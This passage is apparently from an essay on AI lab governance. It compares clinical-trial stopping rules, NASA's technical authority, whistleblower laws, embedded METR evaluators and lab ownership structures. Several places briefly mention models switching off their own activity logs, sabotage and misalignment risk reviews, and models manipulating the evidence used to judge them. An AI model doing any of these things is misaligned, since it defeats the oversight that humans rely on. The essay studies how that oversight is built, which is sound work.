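| Look | Patients in each group | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Gap in standard errors | Decision |
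|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 16 | 12 | 0.8 | Continue |
| Second | 1,000 | 75 | 50 | 2.3 | Continue |
| Third | 1,500 | 130 | 80 | 3.6 | Stop |

The gap at the second look would have been statistically significant if the committee had planned to look only once. Repeated looks create more chances for a false alarm. With five looks and a limit of about two standard errors, a drug that does nothing has a 14% chance of seeming to help or harm at some point, compared with 5% for a single look.

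However, the strict limit can expose more patients to harm before a trial stops. Between the second and third looks at the data, 55 patients died on the drug and 30 on placebo. Committees therefore often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's managers expected their engineers to prove that launching was dangerous.

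The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how such a committee can overcome strong belief. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, confident that this saved lives. Some thought it unethical to give patients a placebo instead. The investigators originally planned to test statistically only for a benefit. In April 1989, on the monitoring committee's recommendation, they stopped giving patients two of the drugs. They reported that 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Because this is a famous success, it is weak evidence of how often committees change a decision.

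AI evaluations have no placebo group, so a lab could copy the separation of roles in clinical trials more easily than the statistics. It could still adopt a simple rule, such as requiring 95% confidence that a new model switches off its own activity log in fewer than 1% of test runs. That would take 299 runs without a failure, because a model that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing that many (0.99 to the power of 299). If a committee outside the research and product teams counted the failures, an engineer who saw six in 200 runs would not have to argue with anyone for a pause.

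Data monitoring committees usually only advise the sponsor, which makes the decision. But a sponsor that ignored one would have to answer to regulators and ethics boards, which most AI labs don't face before a launch. A lab's leaders could also choose sympathetic members, withhold data or bypass the committee. Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board when it tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance.

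### NASA's independent technical authority

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements, grant all waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. The authority would have no responsibility for schedules or program costs. Lawrence Mulloy's six consecutive waivers before the Challenger accident show why it matters who can grant them. NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer.

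The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They chose not to appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July, though that is little evidence of who was right. Unlike Thiokol's warning in 1986, the objection reached the top of the agency and Griffin had to overrule it openly, but the launch still went ahead.

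Most AI companies have promised nothing comparable. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, the median company got 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve got 0% for internal audit. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. But under the policy's April 2026 version, that officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on each risk report and on any training or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. If both executives share a strong belief in the mission, work can continue without agreement from anyone outside management.

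### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

Reporting channels protect the second step, speaking up. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the RSP anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. It promises to investigate, protect people from retaliation and update the board on reports every quarter, including those it finds unjustified. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one board member receives it.

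These promises cover breaches of the policy. An engineer who thinks a release is dangerous but permitted has no breach to report, and the policy permits much more since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. She could instead comment on the draft risk report. Anthropic asks staff to criticize each draft, sends their criticism to the two executives who decide, and later shares it with the board and the Trust. It also gives most staff the final report without redactions, so they can object if the public version is misleading.

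California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a danger to a manager or to state or federal authorities. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Those activities need not be illegal, so the law closes part of the gap that Lawrence Lessig described in 2024. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform their directors every quarter.

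The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect a product engineer who stumbles on a problem. It defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off would probably not have qualified for protection. The state can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. But a company can make violations less likely by writing a vaguer framework, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear exactly what counts as a violation.

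Labs can also lobby over these laws. Mowshowitz describes how, in 2026, Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

A 2019 European Union directive protects a wider range of whistleblowers, including contractors and job applicants. It requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. To be protected, a worker generally has to report a breach of law. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so an engineer could argue that releasing a model without doing so is a breach. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

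There is little public evidence on whether lab employees trust these channels. Labs publish their promises, but generally not how many reports they receive, how many they find justified, or whether any report delayed a release. These figures would be more useful than surveys asking staff whether they would speak up, since people are bad at predicting whether they would. Kroll and colleagues suggest that organizations should also reward "curmudgeons", people who criticize almost everything. At a lab with a strong shared mission, these critics may need more protection from their colleagues than from their managers.

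### Why an outside reader helps

If everyone inside a lab shares a belief, another internal reviewer is likely to miss what the others missed. An outside reviewer can help even without being more skilled, because they make different mistakes. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of what outside reviewers find.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its models were being used. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including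 its own tests.

METR reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's August report, this time about misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

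A weak argument for a true conclusion is still dangerous, because the lab will probably use the same methods on its next model. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a lab rates 95% of the safe models "low risk" but also 80% of the dangerous ones. A model with that rating still has an 8.6% chance of being dangerous. If the lab's methods were better and only 20% of dangerous models got the rating, the chance would be 2.3%. Staff who trust their lab's care may treat a "low risk" rating from the weaker methods as if it came from the better ones.

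Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment, and included that review in the August report. This might catch errors, but it can't replace an outside reader. Anthropic's policy warns that advanced models might manipulate the evidence used to judge them.

METR's independence has varied. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal report. A company can also correct its report during a review, as Anthropic did during METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such corrections are useful, but they can hide how weak the first draft was. In May, METR addressed this by publishing both its original review and an updated one.

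METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, though a company protecting trade secrets would give the same explanation. Secrecy looks responsible to a lab that firmly believes it is safer than its competitors, but it prevents the public from checking METR's conclusions.

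### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. In October it gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, and it cannot veto the conclusions they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

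Embedded evaluators mainly help problems get noticed, since they can see results before the company chooses what to report. Engineers may also find it easier to show a worrying result to someone whose promotion doesn't depend on the launch, but the evaluators can't stop a deployment themselves.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

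The criticism of METR's authority is hard to rebut, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But legal authority doesn't guarantee independence. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners had often deferred too much to the banks.

Evaluators from the same community as Anthropic's staff may share their fear of catastrophe, which should make them search hard for danger. They may also share the view that Anthropic is the most careful lab, in which case they would miss the same things as insiders. A wider mix of evaluators would help. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in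 the company they evaluate. Accenture is less likely to share the community's beliefs, but it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period makes delay the default, so nobody has to object to start it. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model internally to help develop the next one. Staff could test the model during the wait and would have time to raise doubts before the last hurried days, when committed employees seem least inclined to dissent.

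The length of the wait matters a great deal if faults take weeks to find. Suppose testers find half of all serious faults within 30 days, and half of the remaining ones in each 30 days after that. They would find 28% of the faults in Anthropic's 14-day trial period, compared with 75% in 60 days and 88% in 90. The real pace of discovery is unknown, and if most faults appear in the first week, testers would find nearly as many in a short wait as in a long one.

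Leaders can weaken a waiting period by deciding that a new model is not powerful enough to require one, by allowing exceptions for urgent work, or by doing little testing while they wait. A rule that applied to every lab would remove the fear of losing the lead, but someone outside the labs would have to decide which models it covered.

### Who owns and controls the labs

Ownership affects the last step, when a decision to stop has to withstand pressure from investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets them order a costly pause but doesn't require one. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they are unlikely to sue over a launch that came too soon.

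A company of this kind can warn investors that its directors may put the public purpose ahead of profit. Anthropic listed human extinction among the risk factors in its October 2026 prospectus, so its new shareholders would struggle to claim they weren't warned. But the company must also make minimum payments for computing power whether or not it releases a model.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the mission from this pressure. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can change the company's direction through the directors they elect, but that is a slow way to stop a launch. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals create the same danger anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023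 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's structure includes a more direct power to stop a release, even of a model that meets the company's own thresholds. This power belongs to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that has appointed the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms before they allowed the restructuring, which made the company a public benefit corporation too. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

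Even directors who set money aside could reject a pause if they think the mission depends on OpenAI leading. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release. Google DeepMind has no similar structure, since it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company.

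Formal control also depends on employees accepting it, as OpenAI's board discovered when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Employees would be much more likely to accept a committee's order for a long halt to training if they had known the stopping rule for a year and could see the test result that triggered it.
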